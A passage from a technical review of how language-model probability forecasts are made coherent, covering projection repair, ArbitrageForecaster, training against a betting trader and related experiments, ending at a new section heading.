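The guarantee of coherence covers only one program, but a language model may write a new one for each question. Suppose a user asks for the probability of rain tomorrow, and the model writes one of Domke's programs that treat the days as independent. The answer is 0.36. If the user then asks in a new conversation for the probability that it will stay dry, and the model writes a program based on the previous day's weather, the answer is 0.33. Each program is coherent, but the two answers add up to 0.69 instead of 1. LEAP has a similar weakness, because it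 builds a separate model for each question.

Averaging over many programs makes such conflicts smaller but can't rule them out. In the rain example, one program out of 960 received almost all the weight, and another batch might not have included one like it.

The weights can even depend on how the language model writes a program. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, compared two ways of coding a standard model of the effects of coaching in eight schools. One version draws each school's effect directly from a bell curve with an unknown centre and spread, while the other draws a standardised number, then scales and shifts it. The two are mathematically identical, so they should get the same weight. However, the software can't compute the weights exactly and uses a lower bound instead, which is looser for the first version.

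With a common approximation, the second version of the program got 6.1 times the weight of the first. With the procedure Domke used, the ratio was 1.9, and it rose to 8.9 in a larger problem with 64 groups. A ratio of 1.9 would turn an even split between two equally good hypotheses into about 66 to 34. Xu examined 360 programs from six language models and found that some models always used the first version and others never did. If a model uses each version about half the time, the weight of the same hypothesis will vary between runs. Xu proposes generating equivalent versions of each program, checking that they match, and using the tightest bound.

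A simpler safeguard against changing answers is to write the program once, save it, and put every related question to the saved copy. *From Prompts to Posteriors* similarly recommends that AI systems that do science keep an explicit record of beliefs that carries over between conversations and that people can inspect. A saved program can only answer questions about the variables it contains. If a new question needs another variable, the language model has to add it without changing the rest, or the new answers may conflict with the old ones.

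## How are incoherent probabilities repaired, and does repair improve them?

When a trained model gives conflicting probabilities, the most direct remedy is to change the numbers. Projection moves them to the nearest coherent set, which improves their total score whichever outcomes occur. But the improvement is often tiny, and the score of any single probability can still get worse.

### Why projection lowers the total score

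Predd and colleagues proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible world. The penalty can be the Brier score or any other continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually hold. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, credits de Finetti with the first proof for the Brier score. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce built on such results to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

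For the Brier score, the proof is a matter of geometry. With each world drawn as a point, as before, the total Brier score is the squared distance from the model's answers to the point for the actual world. Let $f$ be the answers, $\pi$ the nearest coherent point and $w$ any world. The lines from $\pi$ to $f$ and from $\pi$ to $w$ must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from $\pi$ towards $w$ would bring us closer to $f$. That step would stay within the coherent set, which contains every straight line between two of its points, so $\pi$ would not have been the nearest point after all. With an angle that wide, Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

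$$\|f-w\|^2 \;\ge\; \|f-\pi\|^2 + \|\pi-w\|^2$$

The left side is the original score, and the last term is the score after repair. Repair therefore lowers the total score by at least the squared distance it moves the answers.

In the contract example, projection subtracts about 0.067 from each answer, turning 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 into 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233. The squared distance between the old and new answers is 3 × 0.067² = 0.0133, and the total score falls by exactly that much whichever firm wins. The table compares this with dividing each answer by the sum of all three, which gives 0.417, 0.333 and 0.25.

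| Winner | Original total | After projection | After dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.514 |
| B | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.681 |
| C | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.847 |

Dividing makes the total worse if A wins, because it takes the most away from the largest answer. But if the firms win as often as the divided numbers imply, dividing has an expected improvement of 0.0139, slightly more than projection's 0.0133. Only projection is guaranteed to improve the total for every outcome.

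Projection isn't the only safe repair. Predd and colleagues give an example in which one event implies another, but the forecaster assigns 0.95 to the first and 0.55 to the second. Projection changes both to 0.75, which lowers the total score in all three possible worlds. Changing them to 0.6 and 0.9 also lowers the score in all three, but represents very different beliefs.

The theorem also doesn't help us choose between coherent sets. A coherent set has a better expected score, calculated with its own probabilities, than any other set, so no other set can score at least as well in every world. A model that puts all its probability on C winning is coherent, so a repair of this kind leaves its probabilities unchanged.

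Kelley extended part of the theorem to infinite lists of statements, where coherent credences can still score worse than other credences in every possible case. Suppose someone picks a whole number and a forecaster gives "the number is at least $N$" a probability of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for every $N$ from zero upwards. These credences are coherent, but their total Brier score is infinite whatever the number is. A forecaster who is certain of any particular number, even the wrong one, has a finite and therefore better total.

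### The total can improve while an answer gets worse

If A wins, projection worsens the score of the first answer from 0.250 to 0.321. The total score still falls because the answers about B and C improve by more than the first answer worsens. Someone who only wanted to know about A would have done better with the original 0.5.

Kato points out that projection can also increase the calibration error of the individual answers, even as it lowers the total Brier score. This happens in the earlier counterexample, where a predictor always knows whether a 50–50 event will happen but still gives its negation 0.5. Projection turns 1 and 0.5 into 0.75 and 0.25, and turns 0 and 0.5 into 0.25 and 0.75. The total Brier score halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. But the event now always happens when its repaired probability is 0.75 and never happens when it is 0.25. The answers for the event and for its negation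 were both perfectly calibrated before projection, and both are now off by 25 percentage points.

Repairing the answers to one question by itself also risks making them worse. Kato proved that if an event is neither certain nor impossible, any rule that changes the answers about it will worsen their expected Brier score under some pattern of outcomes consistent with everything an observer can see without knowing the outcomes. Ruling out that harm therefore requires an extra assumption. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) treats a second model as a calibrated reference and uses it to adjust the first model's forecasts, with a proof based on the same geometry. The improvement depends on how good the reference is.

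### Which distance, and which weights?

"Nearest" depends on how one measures distance, and the right measure depends on the score one wants to improve. Hess and Levine describe the matching distance as the expected extra penalty for stating $q$ when the true probability is $p$. For the Brier score, this is the squared difference. For the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, it is

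$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This distance lowers the log-odds of all three bids by the same amount and gives about 0.427, 0.332 and 0.242, close to the other two repairs. The choice of distance matters more when some answers are extreme. If a model gives 0.5 and 0.99 to two wordings of one question, squared distance gives their plain average, 0.745, while the logarithmic distance averages their log-odds and gives 0.909. A designer should use the logarithmic distance only if the model's extreme answers deserve that much influence.

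Repair can also move reliable answers less than unreliable ones. The designer multiplies each answer's distance by a weight, which is larger for more trusted answers. Hess and Levine derive weights for a case where each forecaster reports how often an event occurred in a number of independent trials. A weighted repair then gives the most likely set of true probabilities, if each weight is the forecaster's number of trials and the distance is the logarithmic one with $p$ and $q$ swapped. A language model's answers have no trial counts, so their weights would have to come from something else, such as past accuracy.

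Predd and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when different events have different scoring rules, so it also holds when some answers get more weight than others. But the guarantee then applies to the weighted total of the squared errors, and the unweighted total can get worse. If the answer about A gets four times the weight of the others, minimizing the weighted squared distance gives repaired probabilities of 0.478 for A, 0.311 for B and 0.211 for C. If C wins, the repair lowers the weighted total from 1.650 to 1.632 but raises the unweighted total from 0.900 to 0.947.

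A designer can also introduce weights by accident. Suppose the model also assigns a 0.5 chance to A not winning. This adds no information, since the model already gives A 0.5. But projection now counts that number twice, so it gives A 0.46 instead of 0.433. Hess and Levine argue that when a forecaster's own statements agree with each other, as these two do, merging them with other forecasts should give the same result whichever equivalent way the forecaster states them. Simple projection fails this test, so an overseer could change a repaired answer just by adding redundant questions.

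### Partial repair

Full coherence may be out of reach when there are too many statements to handle at once, but getting closer to it can still help. Kelley mentions work by the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel on the accuracy of credences that are only approximately coherent. For the Brier score, the geometry above shows that moving the answers part of the way along the straight line to their projection lowers the total in every world. Going halfway gives three quarters of the guaranteed improvement. For the bids, halfway is 0.467, 0.367 and 0.267, and the total falls by 0.010, compared with 0.0133 with full repair.

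Lowering only A's probability, from 0.5 to 0.4, also removes half of the excess, but if A wins, the total score worsens from 0.50 to 0.61. The direction of the repair matters too, so a smaller violation is not enough to show that the repair improved accuracy.

### What projection did for language models' forecasts

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, tested projection on systems that divide related questions among several models. The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, two small versions of GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The question sets came from the earlier work by Paleka and colleagues and from the prediction market Polymarket. For each set, Kotawala first made every model's own answers coherent, then randomly chose which model's answer to use for each question. Any remaining incoherence therefore came from combining the models' answers.

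| Link between the questions | Sets with incoherent answers | Change in Brier score after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome happens | 94% | −0.0048 |
| One question negates the other | 66% | −0.0137 |
| One question asks about "A or B" | 43% | +0.0027 |
| One question asks about "A and B" | 33% | −0.0076 |

The theorem already guarantees the three improvements, so they don't test it, but the experiment shows how large they are. It also shows one case, "A or B", where the guarantee failed and the score rose. Bad luck can't explain the rise, because the score could not have risen on even one set of questions if the outcomes had obeyed the rule. Kotawala attributes it to a small fraction of recorded outcomes that broke the rule, for example because a market settled "A or B" inconsistently with A and B.

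The same thing can happen whenever a rule is slightly wrong. Suppose a model gives the three firms 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and projection raises these to 0.367, 0.367 and 0.267 under the rule that exactly one firm wins. If the buyer then cancels the tender, no firm wins, and the total score worsens from 0.22 to 0.34. The model may have left 0.2 unassigned to allow for a cancellation.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the most incoherent question sets. Projection made no measurable difference on the half closest to coherence, but it lowered the Brier score by 0.012 in the next quarter and by 0.054 in the most incoherent quarter. (These figures seem to use a different scale from the table, since their average is larger than the figure in any single row.) Repairing one model's answers produced detectable gains only in the most incoherent quarter.

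The theorem predicts this, because the guaranteed gain is a squared distance. If a model's answers to a question and its negation sum to 1.06, projection lowers their total score by 0.0018, or 0.0009 per answer. The stock forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's test had average scores of around 0.2, so an improvement of that size would be hard to notice. Projection would improve the score much more for a set of answers like one Kotawala describes. Four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest US AI flotation of 2026, and their answers summed to 2.50.

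Stronger models gave probabilities that needed less repair. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average distance from coherence on the Polymarket sets fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the sets were still incoherent.

Kotawala also calculated how much the repair would help someone betting on the forecasts. A bettor who splits a stake in proportion to the raw answers is in effect dividing each answer by their sum. For this bettor, switching to projected answers increased the share of the stake on the eventual winner by about 18% on a typical bet. For bettors whose strategy already corrected the incoherence more carefully, the gain was under 1% and could have been zero.

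### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to repair forecasts automatically, starting from a single question. It works in five steps:

1. It asks an ordinary language model for the probability of the event.
2. It writes related questions that a chosen rule links to the first, such as its negation.
3. It asks the model each of these questions separately.
4. It finds the coherent set of probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the original answers.
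5. It returns the repaired answer to the first question and discards the rest.

If the designer chooses several rules, the system applies them one after another. Each time, it gives its running answer more weight, because that answer already reflects more of the model's forecasts. The market rule behind the fourth step corresponds to the logarithmic score, so the system combines the answers to two wordings of one question by averaging their log-odds. For a negation, it averages the log-odds of the original answer and of one minus the answer to the negated question.

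The repaired answers can still disagree with each other. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. When asked the first question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. When asked the second, it combines 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65. The gap between the first two answers is still 0.10, because each calculation makes a different pair of answers coherent and the system reports only one answer from each pair.

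Running the system on its own output reduces such gaps, because the answers then draw on increasingly similar sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues proved that if the answers converge to values strictly between 0 and 1 as the process repeats, the violation of the chosen rule shrinks to zero. But repetition quickly becomes expensive, because applying all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and each further round multiplies that by 49. They estimated that using GPT-4o-mini would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four.

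They therefore tested only a few rules. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles. Without repair, its Brier score was 0.185 and its average violation across all ten rules was 0.030.

| Rule used for repair | Failures on that rule, before and after four rounds | Average violation of all ten rules after four rounds | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds |
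|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Each of the three repairs reduced violations of the rule it targeted. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repair didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules, but the three repairs had quite different effects. Repairing for negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. Repairing for rewording or for expected evidence improved both accuracy and overall consistency, and the expected evidence repair reduced the average violation of each of the ten rules. These were preliminary runs with one small model, so the improvements may not carry over to other models.

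The theorem's limits can explain how using negation made forecasts worse. Suppose the model overlooks the word "not" and gives 0.8 to both an event and its negation. Repair changes both to 0.5. If the event happens, the total Brier score falls from 0.68 to 0.50, as the theorem requires. But ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer for the event, whose score worsens from 0.04 to 0.25. It discards the answer for the negation, whose score improves from 0.64 to 0.25.

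Repair by negation therefore helps only if the answer to the negated question is accurate enough to be worth averaging in. With plain averages, a Brier score of 0.204 after repair would mean that the answers to the negated questions scored 0.223 or worse. ArbitrageForecaster averages log-odds instead, so its guarantee applies to the logarithmic score, not the Brier score, and the 0.223 figure is only a rough guide.

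The effect on the other rules fits this explanation. If the model often overlooks negations, repair will pull its answers towards 50%, and constant answers of 50% satisfy the rewording rule but violate the conditional rule. After four rounds of repair by negation, violations of the rewording rule had fallen by more than half, while violations of the conditional rule had doubled. The explanation is still a conjecture, but scoring the model's answers to the negated questions would test it directly.

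Rewording avoids the problem because a model is likely to be about equally accurate on two wordings of a question, so averaging its answers mostly removes noise. Expected evidence makes the model predict whether a related event will happen and what would follow if it did, which may bring in knowledge that the direct answer left out. In both cases, the improvement probably comes more from the extra answers than from coherence itself. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing repair by expected evidence with a model that reasons through the same related questions before answering.

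### Earlier repairs of human forecasts and yes/no answers

Researchers used projection on human forecasts before they used it on language models. In 2011, Guanchun Wang, Sanjeev Kulkarni and colleagues applied it to nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people had made about the 2008 US presidential election. Different people had judged different events, many of them compound, such as one candidate winning two particular states, so simple averaging couldn't make the results coherent. The researchers gave more weight to people whose estimates were more coherent or closer to the consensus, and the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than simple averages. Repairing estimates from so many people also pools their knowledge, and there is less independent information to pool when a single model supplies all the answers.

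The first repairs of language models dealt with yes/no answers. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues introduced in 2021, stored a model's answers about everyday things and compared them with a list of hand-checked rules. A solver then looked for the set of answers to flip that best balanced satisfying the rules against keeping the answers the model was confident in. The system could also ask the model a question again with related stored answers in the prompt. Both methods improved accuracy and consistency in a controlled test.

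In 2022, Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced ConCoRD, a system that removes the need for handwritten rules. In their example, a model's answers are that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow doesn't have feet. ConCoRD uses a second model to estimate which pairs of answers are compatible, then uses a solver to choose the best combination. ConCoRD made several question-answering systems more accurate without retraining them. However, the theorem about projection doesn't cover this type of repair. If the model assigns a lower probability to a sparrow being a bird than to it having no feet, the solver may flip the correct answer and keep the wrong one.

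Some recent forecasting systems use another language model to reconcile forecasts. Andrews cites a 2025 system by Alur and colleagues in which a supervisor agent reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event. A supervisor can investigate why the forecasts differ and may find, for instance, that one relied on an outdated report, whereas projection uses only the numbers. But reconciling forecasts of one event doesn't make them coherent with forecasts of other events.

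Kotawala asked a language model to reconcile other models' answers about 100 sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.214 to 0.028, but 15% of the sets ended more than 0.05 away and 7% became less coherent. Projection removed the incoherence completely, in about a millisecond per set. Projection had an advantage because it was given the rules explicitly, while the language model had to work them out from the text. The comparison also measured only coherence, so the language model's answers may still have been more accurate.

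## Can training make a model coherent without a guarantee?

Training can remove most of a model's contradictions on the kinds of question it is trained on. In one set of experiments, it reduced them by a factor of more than a hundred. The training also has to reward accuracy, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving the same uninformative answer to every question. Even then, training doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be coherent.

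### Why ordinary training leaves contradictions

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text. The people who wrote that text disagree, and the model has to predict all of them. Dragonevskiy proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that even a perfect predictor of such text can give the same claim two different probabilities.

Suppose two authors each write 500 documents about a bridge. The first always calls it safe and writes formally 80% of the time. The second always calls it unsafe and writes formally 20% of the time. Then 400 of the 500 formal documents call the bridge safe, and 100 of the 500 casual ones do. The best predictor therefore gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 in a formal text and 0.2 in a casual one. If we read these numbers as credences, a trader can sell a ticket on "the bridge is safe" at 0.8 in a formal conversation, buy one at 0.2 in a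 casual conversation, and keep 0.6 whether or not the bridge is safe. In general, if the two authors write formally with probabilities $(1+\rho)/2$ and $(1-\rho)/2$, the trader keeps $\rho$.

More data or a larger network would not help, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the correct frequencies. Training pushes the model away from consistency. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the author wrote. Here, a model that ignores style and always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.693, compared with 0.500 for the one that uses style. The credences are coherent within each style, since "safe" and "unsafe" get 0.8 and 0.2 in one and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. They conflict only between styles, which training never compares.

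One can object that the style is real evidence, because a formal document is more likely to be the first author's work and a good predictor should take that into account. A single joint distribution over authors, styles and texts contains both numbers, so the predictor isn't incoherent about text. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's style isn't evidence about the bridge. The two prices have to match only where the system's operator has declared two ways of asking equivalent. On this reading, the theorem separates the probability that a text will make a claim, which next-word training supplies, from the probability that the claim is true, without showing a mistake in the predictor.

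The further training that chat models go through doesn't necessarily remove conflicts between their probabilities. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The version trained on feedback had a lower calibration error (0.325 versus 0.365), but its violations of the product rule for two-step questions were 15% larger.

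### Training against a trader

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, taking each credence from the probabilities of the first word of the answer. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit of stake. That was below 0.05, the threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project.

A closer look at the same data found larger conflicts under negation and between formats, when the same question appeared as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. The average profit between formats was 0.151 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. Profit is half the gap between the two answers, so the gaps averaged about 30 and 13 percentage points. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but had median profits of 0.43 and 0.48 on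 comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, where it was less sure of the facts. This pattern fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy notes that it doesn't test the theorem because it was found afterwards.

The first training experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the models, and the second added a term for accuracy. The full objective was

$$\text{error on factual questions} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{trader's profit} \;+\; \mu\,(p-t)^2$$

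The trader always makes the best available bet on a pair of answers. If a statement gets $p$ and its negation gets $p'$, the profit is $|p+p'-1|/2$. If two formats give $p_1$ and $p_2$, the profit is $|p_1-p_2|/2$. In the last term, $t$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This term covers statements used in the bets whose truth is known, but leaves out statements about invented things, for which 0.5 is an honest answer.

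The first experiment had no accuracy term ($\mu = 0$). The trader's profit on negation fell to 0.003 on new statements, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only on the factual questions. However, two of the four runs became coherent by becoming less accurate. They did no better than guessing on chain questions, which ask, for example, whether A is larger than C when A is larger than B and B is larger than C. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every credence was 0.5, and in the other, the credences were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

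The table shows averages over runs. The columns for the untrained model and for facts only come from the second experiment.

| Measure | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and trader | Facts, trader and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Correct on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
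| Correct on chain questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

With the accuracy term, eight of ten runs passed the stability test. One of the other two got clearly worse, and the other narrowly missed the required score on chain questions. The second experiment also used a smaller trader's weight $\lambda$ (0.3 instead of 1) and kept the best saved version of each model instead of the last. The smaller weight can't fully explain the results, because four runs with the accuracy term and the original weight averaged 95.1% on chain questions. Keeping the best version may have helped, since every run in the second experiment used that method.

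The accuracy term also removes some of the incoherence between a statement and its negation, because it teaches the model to give a true statement 1 and its negation 0, which add up to 1. When Dragonevskiy removed the trader and kept the accuracy term, the profit on negation was 0.118, down from 0.282 with facts only. Adding the trader cut it by a further factor of about 80. Between formats, the accuracy term by itself did not reduce the profit (0.137), so the improvement there came from the trader.

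### Larger models and a trader that has to learn

Results were less stable on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit between formats from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, with 51% of facts correct, and another narrowly failed the stability test. Dragonevskiy later tried two separate changes, a smaller weight for the trader and a larger one for accuracy, with two runs of each. All four runs were stable, so the settings may have caused the problem rather than the model's size, though four runs are too few to establish that.

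Zero profit is also less impressive at this size because the untrained model was already close to certain about nearly everything. Its typical answer scored close to 1 on almost every type of question, on a scale from 0 (an answer of 50%) to 1 (complete certainty). Extreme answers pass many coherence tests automatically, as Matta and colleagues found with Qwen's stated confidences. SmolLM3, a model from another family, was confident about real things and unsure about invented ones, so size alone doesn't explain the extreme answers.

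The method worked on a second model family. With Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), the mean profit on negation fell from 0.221 to 0.076 and the profit between formats halved. Accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% without the trader, and five of six runs were stable.

In the earlier experiments, the software was given the logical links between statements. Dragonevskiy also tested a trader that had to learn them. This trader, a small network, divided its stake among four real bets and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features, such as whether a statement contained a negation. By the end it put 75% of its stake on real bets, up from about 50%, and the language model trained against it was as coherent as one trained against the perfect trader. However, accuracy on chain questions fell to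 73.5%.

### Is this better than repairing the answers?

Projection takes much less computation than training, so Dragonevskiy applied it to the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model on 412 statements. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that asked the same thing in different ways.

The drop in accuracy is consistent with the theorem that projection lowers the total Brier score, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each answer is on. Suppose a true statement gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.30 in another. Projection changes both to 0.425. The total Brier score improves from 0.693 to 0.661, but the number of correct answers drops from one to zero. The drop in accuracy may also be due to chance, since 3.3 percentage points of at most 412 answers is no more than about 14 answers.

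Dragonevskiy reports that training against a trader removed the incoherence and that the resulting model got 84.8% of facts right. Most of that accuracy came from training on facts, since the model trained without a trader got 83.2%. A fairer comparison with repair would apply projection to that second model's answers. The experiment shows that training against a trader needn't reduce accuracy, but not that it produces more accurate answers than repair does.

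### Using the whole sure loss as a penalty

A trader who bets only on pairs can miss contradictions among three or more answers. In the contract example, any two of the three answers are coherent, so only a trader who bets on all three can guarantee the profit of 0.067.

Andrews proposes using the full sure-loss measure as the penalty, which catches every contradiction among the answers collected. Software would first generate a set of events whose logical links it knows, such as combinations of rain and sun in two cities. It would then ask the model for each probability, find the trader's best bet and add the guaranteed profit to the training objective. The training needs no labels, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the weather turned out to be, so it can use as many invented problems as computing resources allow. Andrews suggests varying the wording of each problem, so that the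 penalty also covers conflicts between wordings, and having a second model look for problems that expose new conflicts. The questions in a batch should also give the model the same role, such as a weather forecaster, because there is no clear reason for answers given in different roles to agree.

The best bet also determines how the answers should change. In the contract example, it consists of equal bets against all three firms, so lowering all three answers by 0.03 lowers the guaranteed profit by 0.03, from 0.067 to 0.037. But a training step corrects only the answers in the best bet. In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example about a stock, the best bet covered three of the fourteen events, so removing all the conflicts could take many steps.

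Andrews's paper proposes a method but includes no training experiments. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, an abstract by Matta, Naphade and Zou for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes tests of a similar method called Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. This method penalises a model for the profit a trader could guarantee against it on four types of logically linked questions. The abstract reports that it made models more coherent than training on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those in training.

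This is weak evidence for now. The abstract gives no figures and compares only coherence, so the method could have made the models less accurate. A second ICML abstract by the same authors, for *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, covers the same measurements but doesn't mention the method. Their July 2026 workshop paper describes training against such violations as "unexplored".

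### Teaching a model to agree with its own later answers

A model can also contradict itself when it answers the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers visible. The model receives no new information about the question, so its average later prediction should equal its present one. If it gives option B a probability of 0.6 now but 0.75 on average ten answers later, its predictions are incoherent. Reason and colleagues study this kind of coherence over time.

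Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. One was to collect a few ordinary answers to the question and put them in the prompt as "seeds". The other was to train the model with a self-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\left[H\!\left(\hat p^{(k_2)},\, \hat p^{(k_1)}\right)\right]$$

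Here $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the model's prediction for its $k$th next answer, averaged over several sampled sequences. The cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when the earlier and later predictions match. Training holds the later prediction fixed and moves the earlier one towards it, so that the model learns to make the later prediction from the start.

Training reduced the drift a great deal in both models, and the seeds reduced it further. The training questions came from one test of common sense, but the drift also fell on two other tests. Kim and colleagues prove that if the loss is close enough to its minimum for every pair of steps, the remaining drift must be small. This guarantee is conditional, and no one can check the condition for every future question. In practice, the training compared only the first six steps.

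The method assumes that the settled prediction, which Kim and colleagues call the model's true belief, is the one worth having. Their results give reason to doubt this. On the common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time when it answered repeatedly without seeds, so the model can settle on something much worse than its first answer. Using five seeds brought accuracy back to 78%.

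With training and five seeds, the calibration error was lower than with direct questions on all three tests, falling from 0.246 to 0.157, from 0.125 to 0.085, and from 0.107 to 0.067. With one seed, it rose to 0.194 on the second test. Kim and colleagues conclude that less drift doesn't ensure better calibration. Less drift also doesn't make answers to different questions agree, because the loss is computed on one question at a time.

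In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make two ways of eliciting its probabilities agree. They taught it to produce flips for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, but told it the biases of only half. For 40 of the others, they then asked the model to state the bias and rewarded it when the stated number predicted its own flips. If it produced seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 got the highest reward. On the remaining ten coins, which were left out of this training, the match between stated biases and flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model taught the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. So the model had learned something general about reporting its own tendencies, though a stated bias can match the model's flips and still be wrong about the coin.

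### Training on outcomes alone

Training a model for accuracy can make it more coherent, even without a penalty for incoherence. True answers never contradict each other, and Kato proved that calibrated answers are coherent on average. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles and 2,000 yes/no questions from a forecasting site.

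For a news question, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, the model names an answer and gives a probability $q$ that it is right. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ plus a bonus of 1, and a wrong answer earns $-q^2$. Without the bonus, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions, compared with about 4% with the bonus. A correct guess at 10% confidence earned only 0.19 without the bonus, so there was little incentive to guess. The "Unknown" answers resemble the collapse in Dragonevskiy's first experiment, since a reward for honest probabilities can also favour uninformative answers.

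Chandak and colleagues then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks, which were not used in training. The table shows the average violation on each check, using the score based on a trader's guaranteed profit.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
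| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten together | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Nine checks improved, but negation got worse. For a statement with a probability of 0.50, a score of 0.043 corresponds to giving its negation about 0.70, and a score of 0.063 to giving it about 0.74. On Paleka and colleagues' other, sampling-based score, negation worsened by 37%, "or" by 28%, and the total improved by only 4%. (The main text of the paper puts the overall improvements at 44% and 19%, which these averages don't support.)

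Chandak and colleagues don't explain the result for negation. It may be that the model had little practice with statements that something won't happen, because almost all the training questions asked it to name something. Dragonevskiy's results fit this explanation. Practising facts without a trader made the 1.5-billion-parameter model far more accurate, but the average profit on negation rose from 0.237 to 0.282, and to 0.331 in the first experiment. The runs varied a lot, so the rise to 0.282 could be chance. Even so, greater accuracy didn't make the model more consistent on negation, the simplest rule, in either case.

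### What carries over to checks and wordings outside the training

In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, training made the model more consistent on transitivity: if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The theory had predicted no improvement on rules that link three statements, because the trader in these experiments bet only on pairs. The average profit on transitivity fell from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015, whereas training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. On conjunction, the other three-statement rule tested, the profit in the first experiment barely changed, from 0.070 before training to 0.069 after. Dragonevskiy attributes the improvement on transitivity to shared vocabulary. The trader had bet on pairs of statements containing words such as "higher", so the model became more consistent about those words, which transitivity also uses.

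Most of the benefit of training carried over to a new wording. The Russian negations used in training all had a phrase meaning "it is not the case that". When Dragonevskiy tested Phi-3.5 with a phrase meaning "it is false that", the median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the model trained without a trader. But with the familiar phrase the profit was under 0.00001, so the model had partly learned the phrase and not just the rule.

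But users vary more than the negation in their prompts. A penalty computed only on clean prompts would miss conflicts like those that irrelevant remarks caused in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts. Some of Dragonevskiy's initial measurements included irrelevant text, but the reported results of training come from statements built on the same templates as the training data, apart from the one new negation. No one has tested whether the coherence holds in ordinary conversation, where the logical links haven't been listed in advance.

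## Which design forecasts better where both have been tried?

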